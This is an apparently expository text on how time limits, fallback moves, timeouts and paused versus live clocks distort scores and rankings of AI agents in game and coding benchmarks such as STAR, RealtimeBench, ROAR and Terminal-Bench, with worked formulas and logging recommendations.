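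The remaining option is to stop the agent and grade whatever it has produced. In Go, *Agent Plasticity* allows 32 model calls per game, and if the game isn't over by then, the scorer judges the current position. This favours agents that make useful progress early, and it gives an agent that is ahead a reason to use up its calls. Some coding benchmarks also run their tests on the files a stopped agent leaves behind. The record keeps the full final state, but it must also show that the agent was stopped, or readers will mistake unfinished work for a considered answer.

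### How much of the score belongs to the fallback

The *fallback rate* $f$ is the share of decisions that the fallback made instead of the model. If the score is an average over decisions, it is a mixture of two qualities:

$$S = (1-f)\,Q + f\,B$$

Here $Q$ is the average quality of the model's own answers and $B$ that of the fallback's moves, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothetical agent with $Q = 0.80$ runs out of time on a quarter of its moves, and a fallback with $B = 0.30$ makes those moves instead. Its score is $0.75 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.675$. A second hypothetical agent with the same fallback has $Q = 0.72$ but runs out of time on only 1 percent of its moves, so it scores higher, at 0.716, despite its weaker reasoning. The two agents would tie if $B$ were 0.47, and the first would lead if $B$ were higher, with no change to either model.

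To recover the model's quality from its score, one can solve the formula for $Q$:

$$Q = \frac{S - fB}{1-f}$$

If nobody knows how good the fallback is, $B$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The first agent's score of 0.675 is then consistent with any $Q$ from 0.57 to 0.90. The range of possible $Q$ is $f/(1-f)$ wide, minus any part that falls outside 0 to 1, so its width is a third at a fallback rate of 25 percent and about a hundredth at 1 percent. The second agent's $Q$ must lie between 0.71 and 0.72, which is in the middle of the first agent's range. The scores and fallback rates therefore aren't enough to tell which agent reasons better.

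The solution is to measure $B$ by running the fallback alone, as *SEVerA* (2026) does. SEVerA is a method for building agents whose outputs must satisfy a formal specification. Its fallback acts when every answer sampled from the model violates that specification. On airline customer-service tasks, the fallback produced 21.6 percent of the final outputs and scored 5.4 percent when run alone. On DafnyBench, a program-verification benchmark, it produced 7.9 percent of the outputs but scored 29.3 percent alone, because some programs were already correct and passed unchanged.

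Multiplying each pair gives the fallback's rough contribution, about 1.2 percentage points for the airline tasks and 2.3 for DafnyBench, even though the DafnyBench fallback acted less often. These are estimates, since a fallback may do worse than its average on the tasks where the model has failed. *SEVerA* also reports its gains over the best competing method with the fallback cases excluded. The airline gain shrinks from 13.2 to 9.7 points, so most of it came from the model's own outputs.

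*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes software that recorded fallback actions as if the models had chosen them. The models played a bluffing game with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Kimi K2 returned an empty answer in 1,274 of 1,280 records and GPT-5-mini in 1,101, and each time the software silently entered a fixed action that was never a bluff. In the last two rounds, the recorded bluffing rate was 0.344, close to the theoretical target of 0.34 from an earlier claim, but the rate among real answers was 0.52. Since the fallback never bluffs ($B = 0$), the mixture formula implies that about a third of the decisions in the recorded figure were empty answers.

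### When one move decides the game

The mixture formula assumes that each decision adds its own small amount to the score. Games with a winner rarely work like this, and forfeits are the extreme case. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of running out of time on each move, independently of the others. In a game of 40 moves, it forfeits with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

and so loses a third of its games on the clock. In the additive example, with $Q = 0.80$ and $B = 0.30$, the same 1 percent would cost half a percentage point. To forfeit no more than 5 percent of such games, the agent could be late only about once in 780 moves.

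A fallback move lies somewhere between these cases. If $W$ is the agent's chance of winning when it always answers in time, $n$ the number of moves and $c$ the chance that a single fallback move throws the game away, then roughly

$$P(\text{win}) \approx W\,(1-fc)^n$$

When $c = 1$, this is the forfeit rule. For a hypothetical agent with $W = 0.80$, $f = 0.01$ and $n = 40$, the chance of winning is 0.78 if one in twenty fallback moves is fatal and 0.65 if half are. The mixture formula, with $B = 0.30$, gives 0.795 in both cases.

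In XiangqiBench, agents that started with the engine's preferred move won 13.9 percent of their trials, while those that started with any other legal move won 0.8 percent. In 81 of the positions, the defender threatens to mate on its next move, and nearly a quarter of the trials there ended after one move by each side. A random fallback move at the start would have lost many of these games immediately. Success also fell as the required solution got longer, from 11.1 percent for three moves by the agent to 6.1 percent for four, 2.9 percent for five and 1.8 percent for six.

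Multiplying a chance of error at each move would give roughly this decline, but Chai and colleagues warn that errors are not independent. Timeouts aren't either, since they tend to cluster when a service is overloaded or down. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models play a simulated dispute over Greenland, and the simulator enters a default offer whenever a call to the model's service fails. Such failures affected 9.3 to 14.1 percent of rounds, depending on the model, but only 14.5 percent of all games. Unless the games differed greatly in length, most rounds in an affected game must have been defaults.

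Timeouts that come in bursts affect fewer games than the same number of scattered ones, so the 33 percent above is too high for an agent whose timeouts cluster. An evaluator should count the affected games as well as the affected moves. *GENSTRAT* reports both figures. For GPT-5.4, the random fallback made 0.12 percent of the moves and was used in 0.3 percent of the matches.

### Why dropping late moves flatters slow agents

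Late moves contain no evidence about the model's choices, so they can be left out of the score if the delays have nothing to do with the positions, as in a power cut. But reasoning models tend to think longest about hard problems, so leaving out late moves would tend to remove hard positions from the score.

If an evaluator drops the positions on which an agent runs out of time, a slow agent can outscore a fast one that would give identical answers. For example, both might average 0.80 on 75 easy positions and 0.48 on 25 hard ones, which makes 0.72 overall. The fast agent answers all 100 and scores 0.72. The slow agent misses the deadline on every hard position, so it is scored only on the easy ones and gets 0.80. Scoring both agents on only the 75 positions they both answered would remove the difference, but this doesn't work in a full game, because each agent's moves lead to different positions.

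The same problem affects PokéChamp's rating. Its estimated Elo rating (a standard measure of playing strength) was 1300 to 1500 with losses on time excluded, which would put it among the top 10 to 30 percent of players. But the battles that ran out of time were probably longer and more complicated, and nobody knows how they would have ended. If the agent won 75 percent of the games it finished and a third of all its games timed out, its win rate would be 50 percent with timeouts counted as losses and 83 percent with them counted as wins. Publishing this whole range is more honest than choosing one number from it.

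Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) used both rules in one benchmark, *LLM CHESS*. Their agents play full games of chess, first against a player that moves at random and then, if they do well, against an engine with adjustable strength. A request that took more than 10 minutes counted as a timeout. They excluded games with timeouts against the random player to study the models' behaviour. Against the engine, their stated rule was to count such games as losses, because a real opponent would not wait.

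OpenAI's o4-mini never timed out at low or medium effort in the games against the engine. At high effort, it did so in 6 of 33 games against the weakest engine setting. The published score for this setting, 61.1 percent with draws counted as half, covers only 27 games, so it seems to leave the timeouts out after all. It is better than the 53.8 percent for medium effort. With the six timeouts counted as losses, it drops to 50.0 percent, and more reasoning appears to hurt. (With so few games, neither difference is firm.)

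Longer limits didn't stop the timeouts. Against the next engine setting, the model timed out in 8 of 30 games with the 10-minute limit, in 7 of 29 with 20 minutes and in 4 of 6 with an hour. Kolasani and colleagues suspect that certain positions trigger the timeouts, though they also consider OpenAI's servers a likely cause. If they are right about the positions, excluding the timed-out games removes the ones the model handles worst.

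Sometimes a whole model is missing from the results. XiangqiBench excludes trials that end in timeouts or service errors, and requests that fail after all retries leave no record, so the number of attempts is unknown. Three more models, including Kimi K2.6, never completed the test because of request timeouts or rejected credentials, and Chai and colleagues left them out instead of scoring them as losses. That is fair to the models, but someone who wants to use one would need to know which had timed out.

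### Clock losses, illegal moves and unreadable answers

An agent can fail to finish a game without running out of time. Kolasani and colleagues record whether each game ended in checkmate, one of several kinds of draw, too many unreadable or illegal actions, too many exchanges without a move, or a model error. About 58 percent of DeepSeek-R1's games against the random player ended because of bad actions or too many exchanges without a move, and its overall score was 32.3 percent. The score rose to 62.9 percent, and all games finished normally, when R1 and GPT-4.1 Mini only proposed moves and another model wrote the final answer. R1 was evidently better at chess than its first score showed but had trouble with the required format, and extra time would have done little to fix that.

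XiangqiBench breaks down agents' failures in a similar way. The agent sees the board after every move in one setting, but only once in the other, where it must then keep track of the board itself.

| How a failed trial ended | Board shown throughout | Board shown once |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had no legal move left, usually checkmate | 3,124 | 2,777 |
| Agent resigned | 756 | 135 |
| Replies contained no command | 105 | 6 |
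| Draw by repetition | 39 | 56 |
| Limit of 40 half-moves | 29 | 47 |
| Too many actions in one turn | 25 | 0 |
| Agent gave perpetual check, which loses | 16 | 7 |
| Too many illegal moves | 12 | 1,178 |

A single failure rate would hide the main difference between the settings, the rise in illegal moves from 12 to 1,178. Breaking failures down by model is also useful. With the board visible, Qwen 3.7 Max won 6.2 percent of its trials but lost 25.5 percent because of invalid or missing commands. If it had won those trials as often as the rest, its success rate would have been about 8.3 percent, close to GPT-5.5's 9.0 percent.

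The 25 trials that ended with too many actions have a different cause. According to the instructions, the harness would force a move if an agent exceeded the limit, but it made the agent forfeit the game instead. An agent can reasonably risk another look at the board if it expects a forced move, but not if it expects to lose the game. The instructions should state what actually happens when an agent exceeds a limit, whether on actions or time.

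The categories are easy to confuse when a limit cuts off the model's text. Wen and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at a fixed number of tokens and found that the cut usually left no usable action. In one comparison, R1 scored 0.01 under this limit, while DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, scored 0.39. A parser would record R1's output as a format error, although the model had run out of tokens. The harness can also be at fault. *GENSTRAT* reports a bug in its parser that could turn a legal answer into a random move, and its team replayed the affected matches where it could.

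Even careful tests merge some of these causes. PAST-Bench scores both timeouts and crashes as zero, and the "error" category in LLM Chess, 21 percent of all abnormal endings, combines timeouts with error codes from the service. Lucca counts bad moves, service errors and timeouts separately. One of his models had four timeouts in 11,459 decisions and no errors of the other two kinds, so timeouts can't be the reason it lost all 50 of its games against the priority list.

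### What to log for each decision

Lucca's harness stores the latency, the raw reply and the provider's usage data for every decision. A timed test needs a few more fields.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Observation, and the time the harness sent it | Replaying the decision |
| Times at which the answer arrived and the action took effect | Response latency and action age |
| Limit in force and time remaining | Rescoring with another limit |
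| Start, end and error code of every call, including retries | Separating slow reasoning from service faults |
| Raw reply, number of tokens and reason the model stopped | Telling an answer cut off by a limit from a badly written one |
| Action found in the reply, and whether it was legal | Format losses and illegal moves |
| Action applied, and the model or rule that chose it | Fallback rate |
| Reason for any fallback: late, empty, unreadable, illegal or service error | Clock losses as distinct from all others |
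| Move the fallback would have made, even when the model answered in time | Estimating $B$ on the same positions |
| Late answer, if the model finishes after the deadline | Checking whether the missed decisions were the hard ones |

The last two fields are unusual, but recording them often takes few resources. A heuristic can suggest a move at every step in well under a millisecond, and an engine can then compare it with the model's move in the same position. For late answers, the harness lets the model finish in the background and stores the result without playing it. This uses some tokens, and the extra call mustn't slow down the next decision. The evaluator can then grade the answers that missed the deadline instead of guessing how good they would have been.

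## Running the same agents with and without a clock, and ranking them separately

Researchers can often tell from a game's log why an agent lost, but not how it would have done with unlimited time, because every late answer changes the rest of the game. To find that out, they can run the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with the clock paused and once with it running. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 use both settings, and in some of them the best agent in one setting was among the worst in the other.

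### What stays fixed and what can't

In a *paired design*, the evaluator runs each agent on each task with and without a clock and keeps everything else the same, including the prompts, tools, scoring, model's effort setting, and seed (a number that fixes random elements such as the order of the pieces in Tetris). If one of these changes along with the clock, the evaluator can't tell which change affected the score.

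Games with identical settings still differ, because most models vary their answers from run to run. Once two games differ by a single move, using the same seed no longer keeps the rest of the games the same. Running each task several times under each clock setting helps, as does alternating paused and live runs, since a service may be much slower in the afternoon than in the morning.

Some differences are unavoidable. Pan and colleagues keep the seeds, instructions, legal actions, objectives and budgets the same in their benchmark, RealtimeBench, but the timing information that the agent sees has to change with the clock. (RealtimeBench is a different benchmark from *Realtime-Bench*, which uses a token clock.)

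The length of a run is a harder problem. Suppose an agent may take 100 actions, each lasting one second. With a paused clock, the game runs for 100 seconds. With a live clock, if the agent needs five seconds per answer, the game runs for 600 seconds, which gives the agent more time to score and to die. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 34 browser games, keeps its live version as a separate benchmark for this reason and warns against comparing the two sets of scores. Fixing the amount of game time instead removes the problem, but a slow agent then gets fewer actions, which is usually the effect an evaluator wants to measure.

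Few benchmarks run the same agents both with and without a clock. Pan and colleagues list 14 other benchmarks and mark none as having a full paused control, though three have a partial one. Their list leaves out at least two benchmarks that do run both.

### A leaderboard turned upside down

*Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a test built around a two-player war game. Identical armies fight on a map of 15 by 15 hexagons, and each side sees only part of it. Models have unlimited time to think in turn-based mode but lose actions if they answer slowly in real-time mode. Every model plays every other model in the same mode, and the results are used to calculate Elo ratings. The main version of the rating gives the winner extra credit for keeping more units alive and for winning quickly.

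Fourteen models have a turn-based rating and eighteen a real-time rating, but only nine, all open models from around 2025, have both.

| Model | Turn-based rating | Real-time rating | Rank among the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1206 | 843 | 1 → 8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1167 | 1085 | 2 → 3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 1099 | 1181 | 3 → 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1007 | 791 | 4 → 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 1006 | 972 | 5 → 6 |
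| Qwen3-14B | 973 | 1013 | 6 → 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 925 | 977 | 7 → 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 877 | 1157 | 8 → 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 835 | 915 | 9 → 7 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking won every turn-based game but only 21 percent of its real-time games, which put it 17th of 18 in the real-time ranking. The two Qwen3-30B models make a cleaner comparison because they are variants of the same model. The thinking version reasons at length before acting, while the instruct version answers more or less directly. The thinking version scored 128 points higher than the instruct version in turn-based mode and 184 points lower in real time.

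The number of actions explains most of this. The thinking version took 95 actions per game and the instruct version took 492. The thinking version's tool calls failed less often, about 19 percent of the time compared with 31 percent, but it still made only roughly 77 valid actions per game, against 340 for the instruct version.

More actions don't guarantee a better rank, however. GLM-4.6 took only 178 actions per game and finished slightly above the instruct model, although the difference is well within the published margins of error. Li and colleagues attribute GLM-4.6's strong result partly to fast servers, so it partly reflects how the model was hosted.

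A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For the nine models in the table, the correlation between the turn-based and real-time orders is −0.07 by the main rating and −0.03 by standard Elo. Taken at face value, these figures mean the two orders are unrelated.

That reading is probably too strong. With only nine models, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.6 could easily have produced this figure. Most of the disagreement between the two rankings also comes from three models. With the clock, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-32B fell a long way, and the Qwen3-30B instruct model rose a long way. Qwen3-32B also reasons at length and took just 43 actions per game. Among the other six models, the correlation is 0.77, so the clock seems to have left their order much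 as it was.

### Why ratings from two pools can't be subtracted

It is tempting to read the table across and conclude that the clock cost Kimi-K2-Thinking 363 points and gained Qwen3-14B 40. Neither number means anything, because an Elo rating only describes a player relative to the others in the same pool. The standard formula for A's expected score against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

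and it contains only the difference between the two ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone would change no prediction. After each game, the winner gains as many points as the loser gives up, so the average never moves from its starting value. In both of STAR's tables, the ratings average exactly 1000, as they would if every model played twice as well or half as well under the clock.

Qwen3-14B could therefore have played worse in real time and still gained 40 points, as long as its opponents' play declined more. The set of opponents also changed. GLM-4.7, second in the turn-based table, has no real-time rating, and the turn-based table includes MiniMax-M2.1 while the real-time table includes the earlier MiniMax-M2.

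Rating differences within one table are more useful. By standard Elo, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B led the instruct version by 85 points in turn-based mode and trailed it by 124 in real time. These gaps correspond to expected scores of 62 and 33 percent for the thinking version. The two percentages can be compared because both describe the same pair of models playing each other, although games against other opponents still affect them a little. The pair's actual head-to-head results would be better evidence, if there were enough games.

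Five of the fourteen turn-based win rates are multiples of 1/13, such as 0.538 (7/13) and 0.385 (5/13), which suggests that many pairs of models met only once. A win rate from 13 evenly matched games has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the small margins printed next to the ratings can't cover the uncertainty from so few games.

To compare ratings with and without a clock, an evaluator needs the same players in both pools. It also helps to include a player whose strength doesn't depend on the clock, such as a simple program that always moves instantly, and to fix its rating at the same value in both pools.

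### Six games at four speeds

RealtimeBench scores agents on their progress in each game as a percentage of a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake or 260 lines in Tetris. It doesn't use ratings, so one agent's score doesn't depend on another's. The other four games are Mario, Temple (running past obstacles), River (steering and shooting) and Bird (flapping through gaps between pipes).

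Pan and colleagues compared two models on ten test tasks per game. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model run at medium effort, took 19 seconds on average to respond in the live games. Jev, a decision model that scores a list of given options instead of writing out an argument, took half a second. Each model played with the clock paused, at normal live speed, and at 1.5 and 2 times that speed.

| Average over six games | Paused | Live | 1.5× speed | 2× speed |
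|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 43.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Jev | 28.3 | 13.5 | 10.9 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol was better than Jev in every game except River with the clock paused, but Jev was better in all six with the clock running. This conclusion is much firmer than the one in STAR because the tasks, seeds and models are the same in every column and the scores have a fixed meaning.

GPT-6.1-sol's row is flat after the first column because its score was already near the minimum. Its live score of 0.12 in Snake corresponds to about one piece of food in ten games, and four other models got the same score. Its typical answer in Snake took 14 seconds, enough time for the game to advance 21 moves.

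All of GPT-6.1-sol's decline therefore occurs between the paused clock and the slowest live one, where there are no measurements. Running the games at a quarter or a twentieth of normal speed would have shown where the two models swap ranks, and so how much time GPT-6.1-sol needs to keep its lead.

Speed alone didn't produce good play either. Thirteen models played the live games without training on them, and the highest average was 16.62 out of 100. StartLux 27B achieved it despite being one of the slower decision models, at 0.82 seconds per response. The fastest, JevK5 4B, answered in a quarter of a second and averaged 7.42. Open-Jev-2B was about 46 times as fast as GPT-6.1-sol but had practically the same score, 1.65.

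An agent that answers within half a second can still be too slow. Jev typically answered in about a third of a second, but its score in River fell from 41.6 without a clock to 8.6 with one. River runs at 60 frames a second, so about 20 frames passed before a typical answer.

### Results at the floor and at the ceiling

A paired test is informative only if the agents' scores can rise or fall both with and without the clock. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of twelve commercial video games, normally pauses the strategy game StarCraft II while the model generates its next action. In a separate test, the model plays in real time against the game's built-in opponent at two levels of difficulty.

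| Model | Time per step | Hard: paused → live | Easy: paused → live |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6 s | 75 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 s | 100 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 s | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |

The numbers are percentages of games won. The first two models date from 2024 and the third from 2025, so the results illustrate the test design but are not a guide to what models can do now.

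No model won a live game at the hard level, and every model won all its paused games at the easy level, so neither of those sets of scores can be used to rank the models. An evaluator who had tested only the hard level would have concluded that the clock makes all the models equally bad at the game.

At the easy level, GPT-4o won and GPT-4o-mini lost, even though GPT-4o-mini was almost eight seconds faster per step. Park and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has the best balance of speed and accuracy of the three. GPT-4o probably won because it was skilled enough to win despite the delay. The paused games at the hard level had already suggested that GPT-4o-mini was the weaker player, so a shorter delay could be enough to make it lose. Gemini 2.5 Pro played well enough but took more than a minute and a half per step.

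The number of games in the real-time test is unclear. In Orak's main results for StarCraft II, the spread around each average is consistent with four games per model. If the real-time test also used four, GPT-4o won all of them, which a player with a true win rate of 40 percent would do about once in 40 attempts. That is enough to believe that GPT-4o did better than the other two, but not that it would always win.

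### When the order survives

The clock doesn't always change the ranking. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a multiplayer shooting game with their thinking modes switched off. The game either waited for all players or advanced every 250 or 40 milliseconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the slowest model with a typical response time of 3.2 seconds, had the highest average score in all three conditions (0.87, 0.44 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1). The fastest, Gemma 4 E4B, took 65 milliseconds and never scored above 0.08.

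Gemini led even though it rarely acted. Each answer controls the character for one step, and the harness enters "no action" in every other step. Gemini takes 3.2 seconds per answer, so it acts in about one step out of 13 when a step lasts 250 milliseconds (a fallback rate of roughly 92 percent) and one out of 81 when a step lasts 40 milliseconds (roughly 99 percent). A ranking that put Gemini first without these figures would hide the fact that the harness entered nearly all of its moves.

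The averages also obscure a reversal in the models' order. Two of ROAR's four levels pit models against each other, so a model can keep its score simply because its opponents have also slowed down. In those two levels, the score of a policy that acts at random rose from 0.09 to 0.12 and from 0.10 to 0.12 as the clock got faster, because its opponents had become easier to survive. In the cooperative level, where four copies of a model collect coins together with no rival models, the order changes completely.

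| Cooperative level | Typical response | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Rule-based bot | under 1 ms | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The bot is a hand-written program that Wang and colleagues added for calibration. Its own score hardly changed between the two conditions, but it was far behind Gemini when the game waited and far ahead when it didn't. Qwen, which ran on a local computer, also overtook Gemini when the game didn't wait. Evaluators should probably look at scores that don't depend on opponents before concluding that a ranking is robust.

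In Lin and colleagues' latency-controlled games, the clock changed some rankings but not others. GPT-5.5 kept its lead in direct matches but fell from first to last in MonsterShoot. In the cooperative game SharedFloor, its score dropped from 0.368 to 0.048, and its clear lead became a tie with Claude Opus 4.6. A clock's effect on a ranking depends on the game as well as the agents, and averaging over several games can hide it.

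### Two rankings instead of one

Chess has dealt with this problem for a long time. FIDE, the international chess federation, publishes separate ratings for standard, rapid and blitz games. Each player has at most 10 minutes for a blitz game and between 10 and 60 minutes for a rapid game. These limits include any time added per move, calculated over 60 moves. Some players are much stronger in one format than in another, and people don't generally average the three ratings to measure a player's overall strength.

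The Computer Chess Rating Lists, a volunteer project that ranks chess programs, likewise keep separate lists for longer games and for blitz. The volunteers own different computers, so they adjust the time limit to match a fixed limit on one reference processor, which keeps a program from gaining rating points when it runs on a faster machine. Evaluators of hosted language models can't do this because they don't control the hardware, but they can at least record the provider and the date.

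A benchmark of agents could follow this example by publishing one ranking with the clock paused and another for each time limit or live speed. The paused ranking would show which agent chooses better when it can take its time. Readers who have a deadline could use the timed rankings, which should state the limit, the provider, the date and the fallback. Every ranking should include the same agents so that readers can easily see which ones change rank. In STAR, readers have to find the nine models that appear in both lists.

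An average of the two ranks would be less useful than either rank alone. An agent that came first with the clock paused and last with it running would be placed in the middle, a position it held in neither test.

The fallback rate and the share of games lost on time, which was very high for *PokéChamp*, belong beside the timed ranking. Kolasani and colleagues report timeouts in a separate table, but readers would be less likely to miss them in a column next to the score.

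Small differences in rank often mean little, and a leaderboard can show this. *CoArena* (2026) compares agents that operate a computer. It starts two agents simultaneously on identical copies of a desktop, and judges vote without knowing which agent is which. Its leaderboard shows an interval around each rating and groups the agents into rank bands. Agents in the same band count as tied until more results separate them.

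### The score-time curve

Even with separate rankings, the timed one depends on which limit the evaluator picked. A *score-time curve* removes this dependence by plotting an agent's score against the time it is allowed. As the limit gets longer, the curve approaches the agent's paused score.

Once the fallback rate $f$ depends on the time limit $T$, the mixture formula of model quality $Q$ and fallback quality $B$ gives a simple version of the curve:

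$$S(T) = \bigl(1-f(T)\bigr)\,Q + f(T)\,B$$

Two hypothetical agents, one slow with $Q = 0.80$ and one fast with $Q = 0.60$, both have a fallback with $B = 0.20$.

| Time limit | 5 s | 15 s | 30 s | 60 s | 120 s | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow agent: answers in time | 5% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Slow agent: score | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Fast agent: answers in time | 70% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
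| Fast agent: score | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The fast agent wins by 20 points with a 15-second limit, but the slow agent wins by 14 with a 60-second limit. They tie at about 37 seconds, so an evaluator who picks a single limit also determines which agent wins, perhaps without realizing it.

The place where the curves cross depends on the fallback too. The slow agent takes the lead when

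$$\frac{1-f_{\text{slow}}(T)}{1-f_{\text{fast}}(T)} > \frac{Q_{\text{fast}}-B}{Q_{\text{slow}}-B}$$

With $B = 0.20$, the right-hand side is two thirds, so the slow agent has to answer about two thirds as often as the fast one. With a better fallback, say $B = 0.50$, the right-hand side falls to one third, and the crossing moves from 37 seconds to about 16. Improving the fallback this much would make the same two agents swap places under the same 30-second limit.

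The evaluator can calculate this curve from a single run without a limit if the decisions are separate questions and late answers are as good as punctual ones. In a game, the evaluator has to run the game separately at each limit.

Each time limit tested takes a full set of runs, so it helps to double or quadruple the limit each time, which covers a wide range with few points. A few trial runs show how long each agent usually takes, and the limits should range from somewhat below the fastest agent's typical time to somewhat above the slowest agent's. RealtimeBench's live speeds of 1, 1.5 and 2 cover a useful range for Jev, whose score halves across it, but for GPT-6.1-sol all three lie at the bottom of the curve.

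For live games, the horizontal axis can show game speed instead of a limit in seconds. The curve then shows how slow the game must be for the better reasoner to win.

### How certain is the change?

The quantity of interest in a paired test is the change in an agent's score between clocks, and it needs a margin of error of its own. Two separate margins, one around the paused score and one around the live score, don't provide it. For each task $i$, the evaluator subtracts one score from the other and then averages:

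$$d_i = S_i^{\text{live}} - S_i^{\text{paused}} \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\text{sd}(d)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Comparing scores task by task gives a more precise estimate of the clock's effect, because some tasks are hard under any clock. Suppose scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points under each clock, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.6. With 60 tasks, the 95 percent margin of error on the average change is about ±4.5 points. If the evaluator used different tasks for the two clocks, the margin would be ±7.2, and reducing it to ±4.5 would take two and a half times as many tasks.

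When tasks are scored pass or fail, only those whose result changes between the two conditions carry information about the clock's effect. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks with the clock paused and 46 with it running. If it lost 30 tasks and gained 6, its score fell by 24 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Since six tasks were solved only with the clock running, some of the 30 losses are probably due to chance as well.

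Published results can be roughly checked in the same way without the scores for each task. Lin and colleagues give the spread over five games for each clock. GPT-5.5's loss of 0.408 in MonsterShoot has a margin of about ±0.08, so the loss is clearly real. GPT-5.4's gain of 0.105 in LastStand has a range from about −0.02 to 0.23, so the delay may not have helped.

To show that a clock hurts one agent more than another, one has to compare how much each agent's score changes. In RealtimeBench, GPT-6.1-sol's score fell by 42.3 points with the live clock and Jev's by 14.8, a difference of 27.5. GPT-6.1-sol lost more in all six games, but how much more depended heavily on the game, from 5 points in River to 48 in Tetris. If the six games are treated as a sample of all the games that could have been chosen, the 95 percent range for the 27.5-point difference is about 12 to 43 points.

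The margin of error should be based on the number of tasks or games rather than the number of moves, so a thousand moves from ten games count as ten observations. Even those ten may not be independent, because a temporary problem at the provider can affect several games at once.

### What a paused ranking doesn't isolate

When the clock is paused, the agents can use different amounts of computation. In the live games, GPT-6.1-sol cost 51 cents per task and Jev about one cent. GPT-6.1-sol's lead in the paused games may come from better judgment, from far more computation per move, or from both, and the ranking doesn't show which.

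Evaluators can publish token counts and cost next to the paused score, as Pan and colleagues do for the live score. They can also run each model at several effort settings and compare agents at similar cost. Neither method makes the comparison perfectly fair, because prices per token reflect business decisions as well as computation, but readers can at least see whether the winner used twice as many tokens or fifty times as many.

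The harness also contributes to the paused score. Wang and colleagues gave two models a more elaborate harness, with a memory and several steps of reasoning per action. When the game was paused for each move, this harness raised Qwen 3.5 9B's cooperative score from 0.06 to 0.13 and improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score too, but it increased Gemini's typical response time from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. At 250 milliseconds per step the benefit almost disappeared, and at 40 milliseconds Gemini did better without it. A developer who tuned a harness on paused games would have chosen the wrong one for live play.

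In both RealtimeBench and Orak, the models read tidy text descriptions of the game instead of the screen. In RealtimeBench, these include calculated features such as the time until an obstacle arrives. An agent that reasons well but misreads images would therefore rank higher in such a test than in real use, where it had to read the screen.

Pausing the game also removes part of the task. The agent's action applies to exactly the situation it saw, so it never has to predict where an enemy will be by the time it shoots. Two agents with the same paused score and the same speed could perform very differently in a live game if only one of them aims ahead.

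Slow answers account for only some of the trouble agents have in live play. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) examines small, fast models trained to imitate a better decision-maker, in a game and on a simulated conveyor belt. These models lose points when they answer late, and also when their own mistakes lead them into situations where they decide less well. On one of the computers in the study, the two losses were of similar size, and pausing the simulation removed only the loss from lateness. The study recommends reporting the two separately, measured on the computer and at the pace that the agent will have in actual use. A faster server would make little difference to an agent whose losses come mostly from its own mistakes.

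## Setting time limits for long coding tasks

The task timeout is the limit that matters for long coding tasks. Each task has a single timeout, and its length can change a score by ten points or more.

Terminal-Bench is the best-documented example. Each task has an instruction, a container (an isolated computer environment with the necessary software), a reference solution, tests that run after the agent stops, and limits on time, memory and processors. In September 2025, most tasks had a five-minute time limit, but less than a year later the limit was eight hours for every task.

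### A top score with extra time

In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted results for its agent OB-1 that seemed to put it first on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The maintainers noticed that OB-1 had run with a flat limit of 30 minutes per task. According to *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (Terminal-Bench, 2025), this raised the limit on 75 of the 80 tasks, left it unchanged on 2 and lowered it on 3. The maintainers withheld the score but said they believed the company had acted in good faith. By the next day, OpenBlock Labs had resubmitted with the correct limits, and OB-1 was first again.

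The maintainers' reason was that timeouts affect how difficult a task is, just as a student may do better in an exam with more time. On this view, the five-minute limit is part of the task, and an agent with 30 minutes has done an easier one. That is a good reason to give every agent the same limit, but it doesn't show that five minutes is the right one. OB-1's return to first place suggests that its rank didn't depend on the extra time. The announcement gives neither score, so it is unknown how many points the extra time added.

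### Half of all failures

Version 2.0 followed in November 2025 with 89 harder tasks. Task contributors set the limits based on the resources they had used themselves. When the maintainers released version 2.1 in May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that the limits on eight tasks had not allowed enough resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

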